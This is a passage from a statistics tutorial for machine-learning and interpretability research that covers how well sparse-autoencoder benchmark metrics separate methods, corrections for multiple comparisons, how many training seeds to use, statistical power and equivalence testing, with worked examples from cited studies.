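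### How well the benchmark metrics separate autoencoders

A primary metric also has to be precise enough to detect the difference in question. Chanin's audit of SAEBench is the best evidence on this for sparse autoencoders, and much of it is discouraging.

The audit starts with measurement noise. From five evaluations of one trained autoencoder, Chanin calculates how far apart two autoencoders must score, with one evaluation each, before the gap is reliable. Suppose repeated evaluations of one autoencoder have variance σ². The difference between two independent scores then has variance 2σ². Since σ is unknown, the calculation uses s, the standard deviation of the five scores, and takes its multiplier from Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom:

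|Δ|* = t × s × √2 = 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93 s

If σ were known exactly, the multiplier would be 2.77. The extra width comes from estimating the noise from only five scores, which leave the true σ anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times s. Averaging several evaluations of each autoencoder reduces the width. Chanin's general formula gives about 2.3 s for three evaluations each and 1.5 s for five, although the paper prints 1.6 s and 1.0 s.

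This threshold applies to a single comparison. Four autoencoders form six pairs, and the Bonferroni correction for six tests raises the multiplier from 3.93 to about 6.9. For standard probing with five latents, this would raise the minimum reliable difference from 0.012 to about 0.021.

Passing the threshold shows only that two particular autoencoders differ. To compare training methods, Chanin evaluated the twelve Matryoshka runs, from four variants with three training seeds each, at nine checkpoints, which gives 108 scores per metric. The analysis splits the variation in these scores into three parts:

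- the variance of the four variants' averages;
- the variance between seeds of the same variant, after averaging over checkpoints;
- the variance between checkpoints of the same run.

Each part appears below as a share of the total. The minimum differences come from the earlier experiment on the released autoencoder.

| Metric | Minimum reliable difference | Share from variant | Share from training seed | Share from checkpoint |
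|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.008 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Disentanglement | 0.004 | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated-description score | 0.016 | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| Standard probing on 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.012 | 9% | 64% | 26% |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.083 | 5% | 17% | 78% |

In the standard probing row, almost two thirds of the variation between these runs came from the training seed and only 9% from the variant. A team that evaluated one autoencoder repeatedly would miss this and think the metric excellent, because its measurement noise is small.

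To decide which shares were larger than expected by chance, Chanin simulated the same design with pure noise. The variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand simulations. In the actual results, it exceeded 20% for only 7 of the 34 metrics: four measures of reconstruction and training health, two settings of the larger probing benchmark, and disentanglement.

However, the simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, although nine come from each run, which is the pseudoreplication problem again. An analysis of variance on the twelve run averages avoids this problem. It compares the spread between variants with the spread between seeds. Calculated this way from the published shares, the p-value for disentanglement is about 0.10, so that metric no longer clearly separates the variants. The two probing settings have p-values of about 0.004 and 0.008. Either would be convincing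 for a primary metric named in advance, but both miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0015 for 34 metrics. The other four metrics still pass easily because their averages hardly vary between seeds. For the same reason, some metrics that missed Chanin's threshold look better in this analysis.

On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. That count alone is weak evidence that the metrics are useless. If each seed's best variant were drawn at random from the four, all three seeds would differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Chanin therefore treats the nine as an illustration. The result still matters to someone with a single seed, who would see a clear winner on each of these nine metrics and could not know that another seed would give a different one.

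The metrics are not interchangeable either. Chanin ranked autoencoders on each metric and calculated the rank correlation between metrics, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages zero when they are unrelated. The average correlation was +0.44 among four autoencoders with very different designs or numbers of active latents, but +0.08 among the four Matryoshka variants. Individual correlations are crude because each ranking contains only four autoencoders, but the contrast matters because most papers compare similar designs. With so little agreement, a team that can choose its metric after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that favours its method.

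Reliability should not be the only criterion, though. Targeted probe perturbation with 500 latents ranked the variants consistently across seeds, yet its score fell as training went on, so it can't be a good measure of quality. The reconstruction metrics were the most consistent, but they measure how well the autoencoder copies activations, which is not usually what interpretability researchers want to know. A team should choose the most reliable of the metrics that fit its claim. The audit supports the larger probing benchmark for claims about detecting concepts, but the evidence on separating variants comes from one language model and three seeds.

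### Claims about any metric and claims about every metric

The wording of a claim determines whether it needs a correction. Suppose the invented team claims that B is better on at least one of the four metrics. Each test gives this claim another chance to succeed by luck, so the team needs a correction. With Bonferroni's rule, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0125.

Now suppose the team says that B is better on every metric. It doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. If the claim is false, B is not better on at least one metric, and the team will make the claim only if the test on that metric gives a false positive. The chance of this is at most 5%, and requiring the other tests to pass as well can only lower it. Statisticians call this the intersection-union test, and its p-value is the largest of the individual p-values.

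| Claim, if the team fixed it in advance | What the data must show | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Better on probing accuracy | p below 0.05 on that metric | Supported (0.0003) |
| Better on at least one of four metrics | Smallest p below 0.0125 | Supported, by probing accuracy only |
| Better on every metric | All four p-values below 0.05, all in favour of B | Not supported (0.83) |
| Better on the average of the four scores | p below 0.05 for one combined score | Supported (0.020) |

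The last row avoids multiple tests by averaging the four differences within each seed and running one test on the eight averages. Its weakness is that the average weights all four metrics equally, though a point on one may be worth much more than a point on another.

Claiming an advantage on every test requires no correction for multiple comparisons, but it reduces power. If four independent tests each had an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, the chance of all four detecting it would be 41%.

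Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used this test on 24 open language models. They gave the models 2,048 texts and, for each text at every layer, recorded the ten other texts with the closest activations. Two layers count as similar if their sets of neighbours overlap. Wolfram and Schein claimed that, for every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar than other layers.

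Twenty-four models form 276 pairs. When each pair was compared with a t-test, the largest p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁷. But the t-tests treated all the comparisons between layers as independent, and neighbouring layers of one model have related activations. Wolfram and Schein therefore repeated the analysis with a resampling method that keeps blocks of neighbouring layers together. The largest p-value rose to 0.00484, still well below 0.05, so the claim about every pair holds without a correction. A reader who applied Bonferroni's rule anyway would require a p-value below 0.00018 from each pair and reject the claim for no good reason.

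The rule applies only to a list fixed in advance. Without disentanglement, the invented team's largest p-value would be 0.037, and the team could claim that B is better on every metric in the study. That claim would be valid if the team had planned to use only those three metrics, but not if it dropped disentanglement after seeing the p-value of 0.83.

### Where to draw the family

A practical rule for "any" claims is to put tests in one family if a significant result on any one of them would be enough for the team to write the same headline. The invented team would announce that B trains better autoencoders if any of the four metrics favoured B, so all four belong together.

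Tests that address separate questions can be grouped into separate families. Mao and colleagues, for example, ask whether two versions of a model respond differently to identical training data, and whether a model still improves when its prompts contain only random tokens. A false positive on the first question would not support a claim about the second. Controlling errors within each question is reasonable, as long as the paper does not present "at least one significant effect" as its overall finding.

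Dividing tests into families raises the chance of at least one false positive across the study. If a study divides 290 tests into seven families and holds each family's error rate at 5%, that chance could be as high as 35%, and would be about 30% if the families were independent. A single Bonferroni correction over all 290 tests would keep it at 5% but would require p-values below 0.00017. Reporting both versions lets readers see which results remain significant under the single correction and which depend on the division.

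In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) combined an "every" claim with an "any" claim in their audit of a network that predicts age from brain scans. To find which other concepts the predictions depend on, such as sex or blood pressure, they used both their own method and ordinary probes, and compared the two. The top five from each method gave eight distinct concepts. For each one, they tested whether the predictions still depended on it after accounting for age and the other seven.

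They had five versions of the network, one from each round of cross-validation, and required a concept to pass in every round. They therefore took the largest of each concept's five p-values and compared it with 0.05/8, or 0.00625, because any of the eight concepts could have produced a finding. They didn't pool the p-values because the rounds reused the same participants, so pooling would have counted the same people several times.

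| Concept | Ranked in the top five by | Largest p-value in five rounds | Passes at 0.05 | Passes at 0.00625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition date | New method | Below 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Reaction time | Both | Below 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Alcohol use | New method | Below 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure | Both | 0.0065 | Yes | No |
| Household income | Probes | 0.011 | Yes | No |
| Employment status | Probes | 0.15 | No | No |
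| Sex | Probes | 0.44 | No | No |
| Scanner table position | New method | 0.48 | No | No |

Rane and colleagues conclude that the test confirms exactly the three concepts their method ranked highest after age, and none that only the probes ranked highly. Both parts of this conclusion depend on the correction. Without it, blood pressure and household income would also pass, and only the probes ranked household income highly. Holm's method, which gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's rule but is less strict, would also pass both.

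A correction usually makes it harder for researchers to support their own claims. In this case it also helped the claim, because part of the argument was that the rival method's concepts would not be significant. When a conclusion relies on a lack of significance, a larger family of tests or a stricter correction makes it easier to reach, so the uncorrected results are worth checking too.

More often, researchers have an incentive to make the family too small. In the invented study, the description score's p-value of 0.015 fails in a family of four tests, where the threshold is 0.0125. If the team decided that disentanglement was a different sort of metric and moved it to its own family, the threshold would rise to 0.0167 and the description score would pass. In the extreme case, every test has its own family and there is no correction. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, so the team has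 to write down the family beforehand and justify it by the claim being tested.

A useful plan fits on one page. For the invented study, it would include the exact version of each metric, the choice of primary metric, the layer, the prompts, the tests in each family, and the rule for excluding a failed run. It would also define an observation as the paired difference for one training seed. A dated public copy lets readers check that the plan was written before the results.

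### Choices that never reach the results table

A team that reports four metrics in a results table may have made many more comparisons. It might have tried several layers and kept the one where B did best, or adjusted the threshold for counting a latent as active. If A and B were equally good and the team tested twelve independent layers at the 5% level, it would find a significant difference in at least one of them 46% of the time. Real layers are related, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

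Automated descriptions involve especially many such choices. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of them: the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. A team with four text collections, two description models and three wordings would have 24 possible pipelines, before counting different random draws. Across two language models and four scoring methods, the four choices together accounted for more of the variance in feature scores than the autoencoder's design did.

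On one scoring method for the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. The largest share for design was 11%, and in that case the choice of texts accounted for 50%. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features under one draw overlapped with the top ten under another about as much as expected by chance.

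These figures are for individual features, and an average over many features varies much less. Chanin's description scores, averaged over 1,000 latents, had a standard deviation of only 0.004 between evaluation seeds. The random draw is therefore a serious problem when choosing ten features to study, but a smaller one when comparing two autoencoders on their average scores. Averaging does not remove the effect of the text collection. On Pythia-160M, one scoring method's average ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the texts, so scores from papers that use different collections aren't directly comparable. Comparing an old score for A with a new score for B is risky for the same reason.

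The invented team can train a few extra seeds, use them to pick the layer and the prompts, and then freeze those settings for the eight test seeds. Or it can choose on the same eight seeds and count every option it tried. If it had tried three description prompts and kept the best, multiplying the raw p-value of 0.015 by three for the prompts would give 0.045, and multiplying again by four for the metrics would give 0.18.

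If a team looks at the data, chooses the most promising layer and runs only one test, that test needs the same treatment, because different data would have led the team to test a different layer.

### Testing against random networks

Counting every test protects against chance findings, but not against effects that would be just as large in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes checking for those effects with a test against random networks.

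In Chanin's audit, an autoencoder with random weights, adjusted to activate about as many latents as the trained one, reached a probing accuracy of 0.744 and a description score of 0.694. The trained autoencoder scored 0.858 and 0.790. A test of whether 0.744 exceeds guessing would probably be significant after any correction, yet the random autoencoder has learned nothing, so the relevant result is the gap of 0.114 between the two probing accuracies.

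The proposed test runs the same analysis on a set of networks with the same architecture but random weights. With K random networks, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1), where b is the number of random networks that match or beat the trained network's score. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. This is low enough for one test at the 0.05 level, but a study that applies Bonferroni's rule to four tests would need at least 79 random networks to get a p-value as low as 0.0125.

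This approach can also account for the search over layers. If the researcher keeps the best of twelve layers in the trained network, they should do the same in each random network, so that the trained network's best score is compared with other best scores rather than with a typical layer's score.

Full randomisation is one option, and each alternative tests something different. Resetting one block of the network shows whether the result depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do when there is no real relationship to find. Using an early checkpoint shows whether the finding requires the later stages of training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that most of these comparisons take little compute, since many require no retraining.

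The invented study compares B with A, so it can claim that B scores higher without using a random network. It would need one to claim that B's features reveal what the language model has learned. Even then, beating the random networks would not show that the explanation is unique. The paper points out that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and neither a correction nor a random baseline can distinguish between them.

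### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians think researchers should not routinely correct for multiple tests. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case for this view in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that correcting means treating chance as the default explanation for everything researchers observe, which is a strange starting point for a science that assumes nature has regularities. It also reduces false positives only by missing more real effects. Rothman thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

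The invented study shows why this is appealing. B's advantage on the description score is significant if the team measured only that score, but not if it also measured three other metrics. The eight differences are the same in both cases, and it seems odd that measuring a disentanglement score should change what they mean.

The usual reply is that a correction accounts for how the result was selected as well as the data behind it. A team that will report whichever metric favours its method makes false claims more often when it has more metrics. Rothman's position is strongest when researchers report every comparison and treat none as final, as is typical of exploratory work, and much weaker when the abstract mentions only the metrics on which the new method won.

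Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima make a different objection in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). They doubt that any real effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about estimates that have the wrong sign or are much too large. They propose a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards the group's average, moving noisy estimates furthest. Classical corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the intervals around them.

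Shrinkage toward the mean would change the estimates in the invented disentanglement data only slightly. The eight differences have a variance of 0.38, and measurement noise explains only 0.04 of that, so each estimate would keep about 90% of its distance from the mean. B's advantage of 0.9 points on seed 7 would shrink to 0.81 and would still describe only the two autoencoders from that seed.

Multilevel models work well for a large set of similar effects, such as one contrast measured at every layer. They are less suitable for four metrics that measure different things, because four values give a poor estimate of how widely such effects vary and there is no strong reason to pull them towards a common average. They also need the complete set of comparisons. If the team fits the model only to the metrics it liked, the estimates will still be too high.

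Individual tests can also stay uncorrected when the claim is about how many cases show an effect rather than which ones. On the description score, five of the eight per-seed tests favour B at the 0.05 level and none favours A. If every pair of autoencoders were truly equal, we would expect 0.4 false positives among eight tests. Five is far too many to be chance, and the team can say so without correcting each test. It can't present seed 7 as a proven case, because that would be a claim about one of the eight tests and would need the correction.

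In most studies, the disagreement matters less if researchers publish the full list of tests with raw p-values and say which conclusions a correction would change. In the invented study, B's advantage on probing accuracy is significant with or without a Bonferroni correction over the four metrics, but its advantages on loss recovered and the description score are significant only without it.

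## How many seeds to train, and what a non-significant result shows

The plan also has to set the number of training seeds, which depends on how many tests are in the family. A team that adds tests after training may find that it trained too few seeds for any result to pass the correction for multiple comparisons.

### The smallest p-value a design can reach

The limit is easiest to see with the sign-flip test, an exact test for paired differences. If the choice of method had no effect, each seed's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test compares the observed mean difference with the means under all 2ⁿ ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the n seeds' differences. The mean is furthest from zero when every seed favours the same method, which happens in only two assignments, one for each method. The two-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/2ⁿ.

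With m tests, Bonferroni's rule requires 2/2ⁿ ≤ 0.05/m. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 1 + log₂(m/0.05)

| Tests in the family | Threshold for each test | Seeds needed | Smallest possible p-value with that many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 8 | 0.0078 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 8 | 0.0078 |
| 7 | 0.0071 | 9 | 0.0039 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 11 | 0.00098 |

With five paired seeds, a two-sided sign test can't reach p < 0.05, even if method B beats method A by twenty points on every seed. There are 32 possible patterns of wins and losses, and two of them are that one-sided, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Scoring the runs on more prompts doesn't lower this minimum, because it depends on the number of seeds.

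The numbers in the table are minimums. With eight seeds, the next smallest p-value after 0.0078 is 4/256, or 0.0156, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for four tests. The invented team therefore needs all eight seeds to agree on a metric to get a significant result, and the seeds agree only on probing accuracy.

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to look up evidence before answering questions, using eight paired seeds for each method. Four of their six primary comparisons tested the new method against two rivals on two sets of questions, and the other two concerned a single training update. They used exact sign-flip tests with Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, as Bonferroni's does. With eight seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0078, which becomes 0.047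 when multiplied by six, just under 0.05. No comparison could therefore be significant unless at least one went the same way in all eight seeds. A seventh comparison would have raised the smallest possible corrected p-value to 0.055, making a significant result impossible. With ten seeds, they could have run up to 25 tests and still been able to find a significant result.

The t-test has no such minimum p-value, so it could give 0.0003 for probing accuracy with eight seeds. That value depends on the assumption that the differences follow a normal distribution, and eight observations are too few to check the distribution's tails.

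### The smallest difference a study can detect

A study can have enough seeds to make a significant result possible but still unlikely. Its power is the probability of a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that gives a chosen power, usually 80%.

For a paired t-test, the calculation needs the number of seeds n, the significance threshold, and the standard deviation σ of the differences between methods. If the true mean difference is D, the test statistic can be written as

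T = (Z + λ)/√(V/(n − 1)), with λ = D√n/σ

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and V is an independent chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The denominator is random because the team has to estimate σ from a few seeds. When D is zero, T follows the ordinary t distribution. When D is not zero, the random denominator stretches the distribution as well as shifting it, so T follows the noncentral t distribution. Power is the probability that T lies beyond the critical value.

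Many people take the shortcut of treating σ as known and calculate the minimum detectable effect as (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n. For loss recovered, where the standard deviation is 1.10 points, the shortcut gives 1.8 points with three seeds, while the exact answer is 3.6. After a Bonferroni correction for four tests, the shortcut gives 2.1 points and the exact answer is 7.2.

| Paired seeds | Minimum detectable effect at 0.05, in points | At 0.05/4, in points |
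|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Correcting for four tests doubles the minimum detectable effect with three seeds but raises it by only about a quarter with twelve, because the t distribution has very heavy tails when there are few degrees of freedom. With three seeds, the critical value rises from 4.3 to 8.9.

The smallest detectable difference scales with the standard deviation. On a noisier metric, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, three pairs of runs could detect a difference of about 18 points at a significance threshold of 0.05. Correcting for six tests raises that minimum to about 44 points. Few changes to a training method have effects that large, so a three-seed study of such a metric would almost certainly end without a significant result.

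Suppose the invented team had decided beforehand that a 1-point advantage on loss recovered was worth finding. With eight seeds, the team would have had about a 60% chance of detecting a true advantage of exactly that size with one test and a 31% chance with four. For an 80% chance, it would have needed 12 seeds with one test or 17 with four.

Low power also inflates significant estimates. With eight seeds and an estimated standard deviation of 1.10, the observed mean has to exceed about 1.3 points to be significant after correction for four tests. If the true advantage is 1 point, any significant estimate would be at least about 0.3 points too high.

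### Why a failed test is not evidence of equality

B's advantage on the description score is no longer significant after the Bonferroni correction, but this does not show that the two methods describe features equally well. The 98.75% confidence interval, which matches the corrected threshold, runs from −0.04 to 1.64 points. It only just includes zero, and it also includes an advantage twice the observed mean of 0.8.

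If B's improvement is significant for probing accuracy but not for the description score, it doesn't follow that B improves probing accuracy more. That claim is about the difference between two effects and needs its own test.

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tests scores for choosing which step of a language-model agent's failed attempt to replay with a different action. The agents play a text game about household tasks. Across 30 failures, choosing the step by the model's confidence raised the success rate by 3.33 percentage points compared with choosing at random. The interval, adjusted for seven comparisons, ran from −2.08 to 13.33. Zhang had set 5 points as the smallest gain that would matter in practice, so the data are compatible with no gain and with a gain more than twice that size. Zhang calls the comparison unresolved and does not claim that the scores are useless.

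A follow-up experiment trained a model for six updates with and without information about how each attempt ended. With the extra information, the model scored 1.56 points higher after three updates but 1.56 points lower after six. The interval for the six-update difference ran from −10.16 to 7.03 points, and even that left out variation between training seeds, because the experiment used only one seed.

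### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim of no difference, a team has to decide how small a difference would be too small to matter. It then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. This limit is the equivalence margin, M. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, reverses the ordinary null hypothesis. The null is now that the methods differ by at least M, and the team has to reject it in both directions:

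t₋ = (mean + M)/standard error, which must be large enough to reject a true difference of −M or lower

t₊ = (mean − M)/standard error, which must be low enough to reject a true difference of M or higher

The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two p-values. This is another "every" claim because both tests have to pass, so a single pair of tests needs no correction. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and M gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate in its own direction.

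In the invented study, disentanglement is the natural metric for an equivalence test. The mean difference is 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.22, so the 90% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.46. If the team had fixed a margin of 0.5 points before training, it could claim that the methods are equivalent on this metric (p = 0.039), but with a margin of 0.4 it could not. A team that has already seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to show equivalence, so the plan should specify the margin along with the primary metric.

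The claim would cover only the average over training seeds, not any particular pair of autoencoders. If the team also wanted a separate equivalence claim for each of the other three metrics, it would need to correct for multiple comparisons, and 0.039 would no longer be enough.

### How many runs equivalence takes

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) starts by comparing two training methods with two runs each. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the trained networks could tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The methods differed by 0.0056, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.33). The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times the width of the required range of −0.01 to 0.01. In simulations with the same variance, two runs per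 method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical.

For two independent groups of runs, Knopov and Shvai derive the approximate number needed in each group when the true difference is zero:

n ≥ 2τ²(z₁₋α + z₍₁₊π₎/₂)²/M²

Here τ² is the variance between runs of one method, α is the significance level, π is the desired power, and each z is a quantile of the normal distribution. For 80% power at α = 0.05, the formula gives about 17 × (τ/M)² runs per method, so halving the margin M quadruples the number of runs. In their example, a version of the formula adjusted for small samples gave 12 runs per method. If the true difference had been the observed 0.0056, the same margin would have required about 42 runs per method, because the true difference would have been closer to the edge of the margin.

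For a paired design, the variance of the paired differences replaces 2τ² in the formula. For disentanglement that variance is 0.38, and the small-sample version of the formula gives 15 seeds for a margin of 0.5. The hypothetical team was somewhat lucky to get its result with eight.

Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on a public collection of 1,000 small image networks that differ only in their training seed. They repeatedly drew two groups from the collection, so the true difference was zero, and counted how often the groups passed the equivalence test. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 1.36 percentage points, so the formula gives 33 runs per group for a margin of 1 point. Groups of that size passed 80% of the time, as intended. When they shifted one group by exactly the margin, at most 5.5% of draws wrongly passed, close to the nominal 5%.

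They also used MultiBERTs, a set of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from its own seed. The number of runs required depended on the task. Showing that two methods are equivalent to within 1 percentage point would take 5 runs per method on SST-2, which classifies the sentiment of film reviews, but 636 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.5 points on SST-2 and 6.1 on RTE. A one-point margin is impractical on RTE, and even a five-point margin would take 27 runs per method.

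The comparisons between training settings illustrate possible outcomes of an equivalence test. The image networks in the table below come from a companion collection with ten seeds per setting. MNLI is a much larger test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Comparison | Matched pairs | Difference, in points | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, image networks | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Equivalent |
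| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Equivalent, although the difference is not zero |
| Two learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Undecided, although the difference is not zero |
| Two lengths of training, RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | Undecided |
| Two learning rates, RTE | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | Different by more than the margin |

Neither the difference between the optimisers nor the difference between the lengths of training on RTE is significant. The intervals rule out a difference of 1 point between the optimisers, but longer training could still change accuracy on RTE by nine points.

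Ten pairs were enough to show equivalence for the optimisers, but fewer usually would not have been. Knopov and Shvai tried every subset of two pairs from the ten and found equivalence in only 4% of them. For subsets of five pairs, the rate was 7%.

All of these calculations need a standard deviation, which the team doesn't know before training. A small pilot can provide an estimate, but it is often too low. When Knopov and Shvai simulated pilots of five runs per method on the image networks, two thirds of them led to a study that was too small. Studies planned for 80% power reached only 60% to 66%. Part of the problem was that a few seeds trained badly, and ten pilot runs had a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. Using the one-sided 80% upper confidence bound for the variance, instead of the estimate itself, raised the power to between 78% and 80% but required about 50%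 more runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, because otherwise the same data determine both the size of the study and its result.

### Seventy-five circuits in Pythia

Claims of no difference are common in interpretability, such as the claim that two circuits do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to copy the word that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, so the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D.

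The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each of the five models and five conditions, they drew three new samples of words and searched for a circuit on each, which gave 75 circuits. The search removed connections one at a time if doing so barely changed the model's output. The researchers did not retrain the models, so the three searches repeat the search but not the training, and the findings are about these five models.

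Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. In the largest model, the average index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. The gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models, and all five confidence intervals excluded zero. From this result alone, the researchers could have reported that the models have specialised circuits for rare words.

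To check whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, where 1 means every answer is correct. Across the five models, the average gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

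The original condition still had a small advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029, which was significant in all five models. The case against specialisation therefore can't be based on a non-significant result in the main analysis. The researchers argue that the advantage probably comes from how they disabled connections outside the circuit, by filling them with activations from a corrupted prompt. When they set those activations to zero or to an average value instead, the advantage was no longer significant.

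This part of the argument is weak. When activations were set to zero, the added connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004 in the three largest models, so there was hardly any gain to compare. When activations were set to average values, the estimated advantage in those models was 0.048 to 0.069, larger than under the original method. It was not significant because the results varied more, and the lack of significance is not evidence that the advantage had disappeared.

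The analysis of a second task, subject–verb agreement, is more careful. It compares three frequency bands, again with three extractions each. Extractions in the same draw share test data, so the researchers didn't treat every result as independent and used an exact test that reassigns the three circuits to the three bands within each draw. Each draw allows 3! = 6 assignments, so three draws allow 6³ = 216, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/216, or about 0.0046.

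They tested all five models and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which controls the false discovery rate. Only Pythia 410M passed, with an advantage of 0.019. Its raw p-value was the lowest the test could give, and its corrected value was 0.023. With only two extractions per band, the lowest possible p-value would have been 1/36, and this model could not have passed unless other models also had low p-values, however large its advantage. Pythia 70M had almost the same advantage, 0.018, but a corrected p-value of 0.069. This difference in significance doesn't show that one model specialises and the other doesn't.

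For this task, the researchers also tested directly whether the advantage in Pythia 410M depended on how they disabled connections. Neither comparison was significant after correction, and they conclude that the data do not show that the advantage is an artefact.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their main experiment had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could easily have missed smaller advantages.

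A positive control shows that the method can detect complete specialisation. The researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on the first word of the prompt, and confirmed separately that six of the networks used different components for each rule. In all six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method is therefore unlikely to be completely broken, but it may still miss partial specialisation.

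An equivalence margin would make the claim more precise. Suppose the researchers had decided in advance to call connections general if they gave other conditions at least 90% of the benefit they gave their own. The 95% intervals for the three largest models lie above 90%. Pythia 160M narrowly misses the margin, with an interval from 89% to 96%, and Pythia 70M clearly misses it, with an interval from 74% to 91%. None of the intervals includes 100%, so the three largest models would show a real difference that is too small to matter by this standard. But the intervals may be too narrow, because there were only three extractions per condition.

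The researchers recommend at least five extractions per condition for models with a billion parameters or more. The original 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, and using five extractions throughout would raise that to roughly 1,200.

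## Correcting with Bonferroni, Holm and false discovery rate methods

The invented team can claim that B is better on one, two or three metrics, depending on which correction it applies to its family of four tests. The Bonferroni and Holm methods control the family-wise error rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

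### Bonferroni's rule

Bonferroni's rule compares each of the m p-values with α/m, where α is the error rate the team accepts for the whole family, usually 0.05. The proof needs only one inequality, the union bound. For any events E₁ to E_m,

P(at least one event happens) ≤ P(E₁) + … + P(E_m)

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts cases where events happen together more than once. Let each event be a false positive on one test. Only a test with a true null hypothesis can produce a false positive, and it does so with probability at most α/m. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false positive is at most m₀ × α/m, which cannot exceed α.

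This proof holds however the tests are related, although EGAP presents the rule as a correction for independent tests. Independence would barely change the threshold. For four independent tests, the exact threshold is 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or 0.0127, instead of 0.0125. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* points out that a much milder correction is possible only if the tests are positively associated.

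The team can multiply each p-value by m, capping the result at 1, and compare the adjusted p-values directly with 0.05. The description score's p-value rises from 0.015 to 0.062 and loss recovered's from 0.037 to 0.147 (calculated from unrounded p-values). Only probing accuracy, at 0.001, remains significant.

The Bonferroni divisor has to be the number of tests the claim covers. *GENIE* (2026), which introduces a measure of how novel a story is, tests four ways of making language models more original, each on six features of their stories. It uses a threshold of 0.008 (0.05/6), and 13 of the 24 tests pass. That threshold is right for a claim about one of the four methods, which covers six tests. A claim that at least one method improves at least one feature covers all 24 tests. For that claim, the chance of a false positive at 0.008 could be almost 20%, and the threshold would have to be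 0.002 (0.05/24).

### Holm's step-down rule

Bonferroni's rule divides by m throughout, as if every null hypothesis might be true. Holm's rule relaxes the threshold each time it rejects one:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is above the threshold, stop, and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise, declare it significant and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on.
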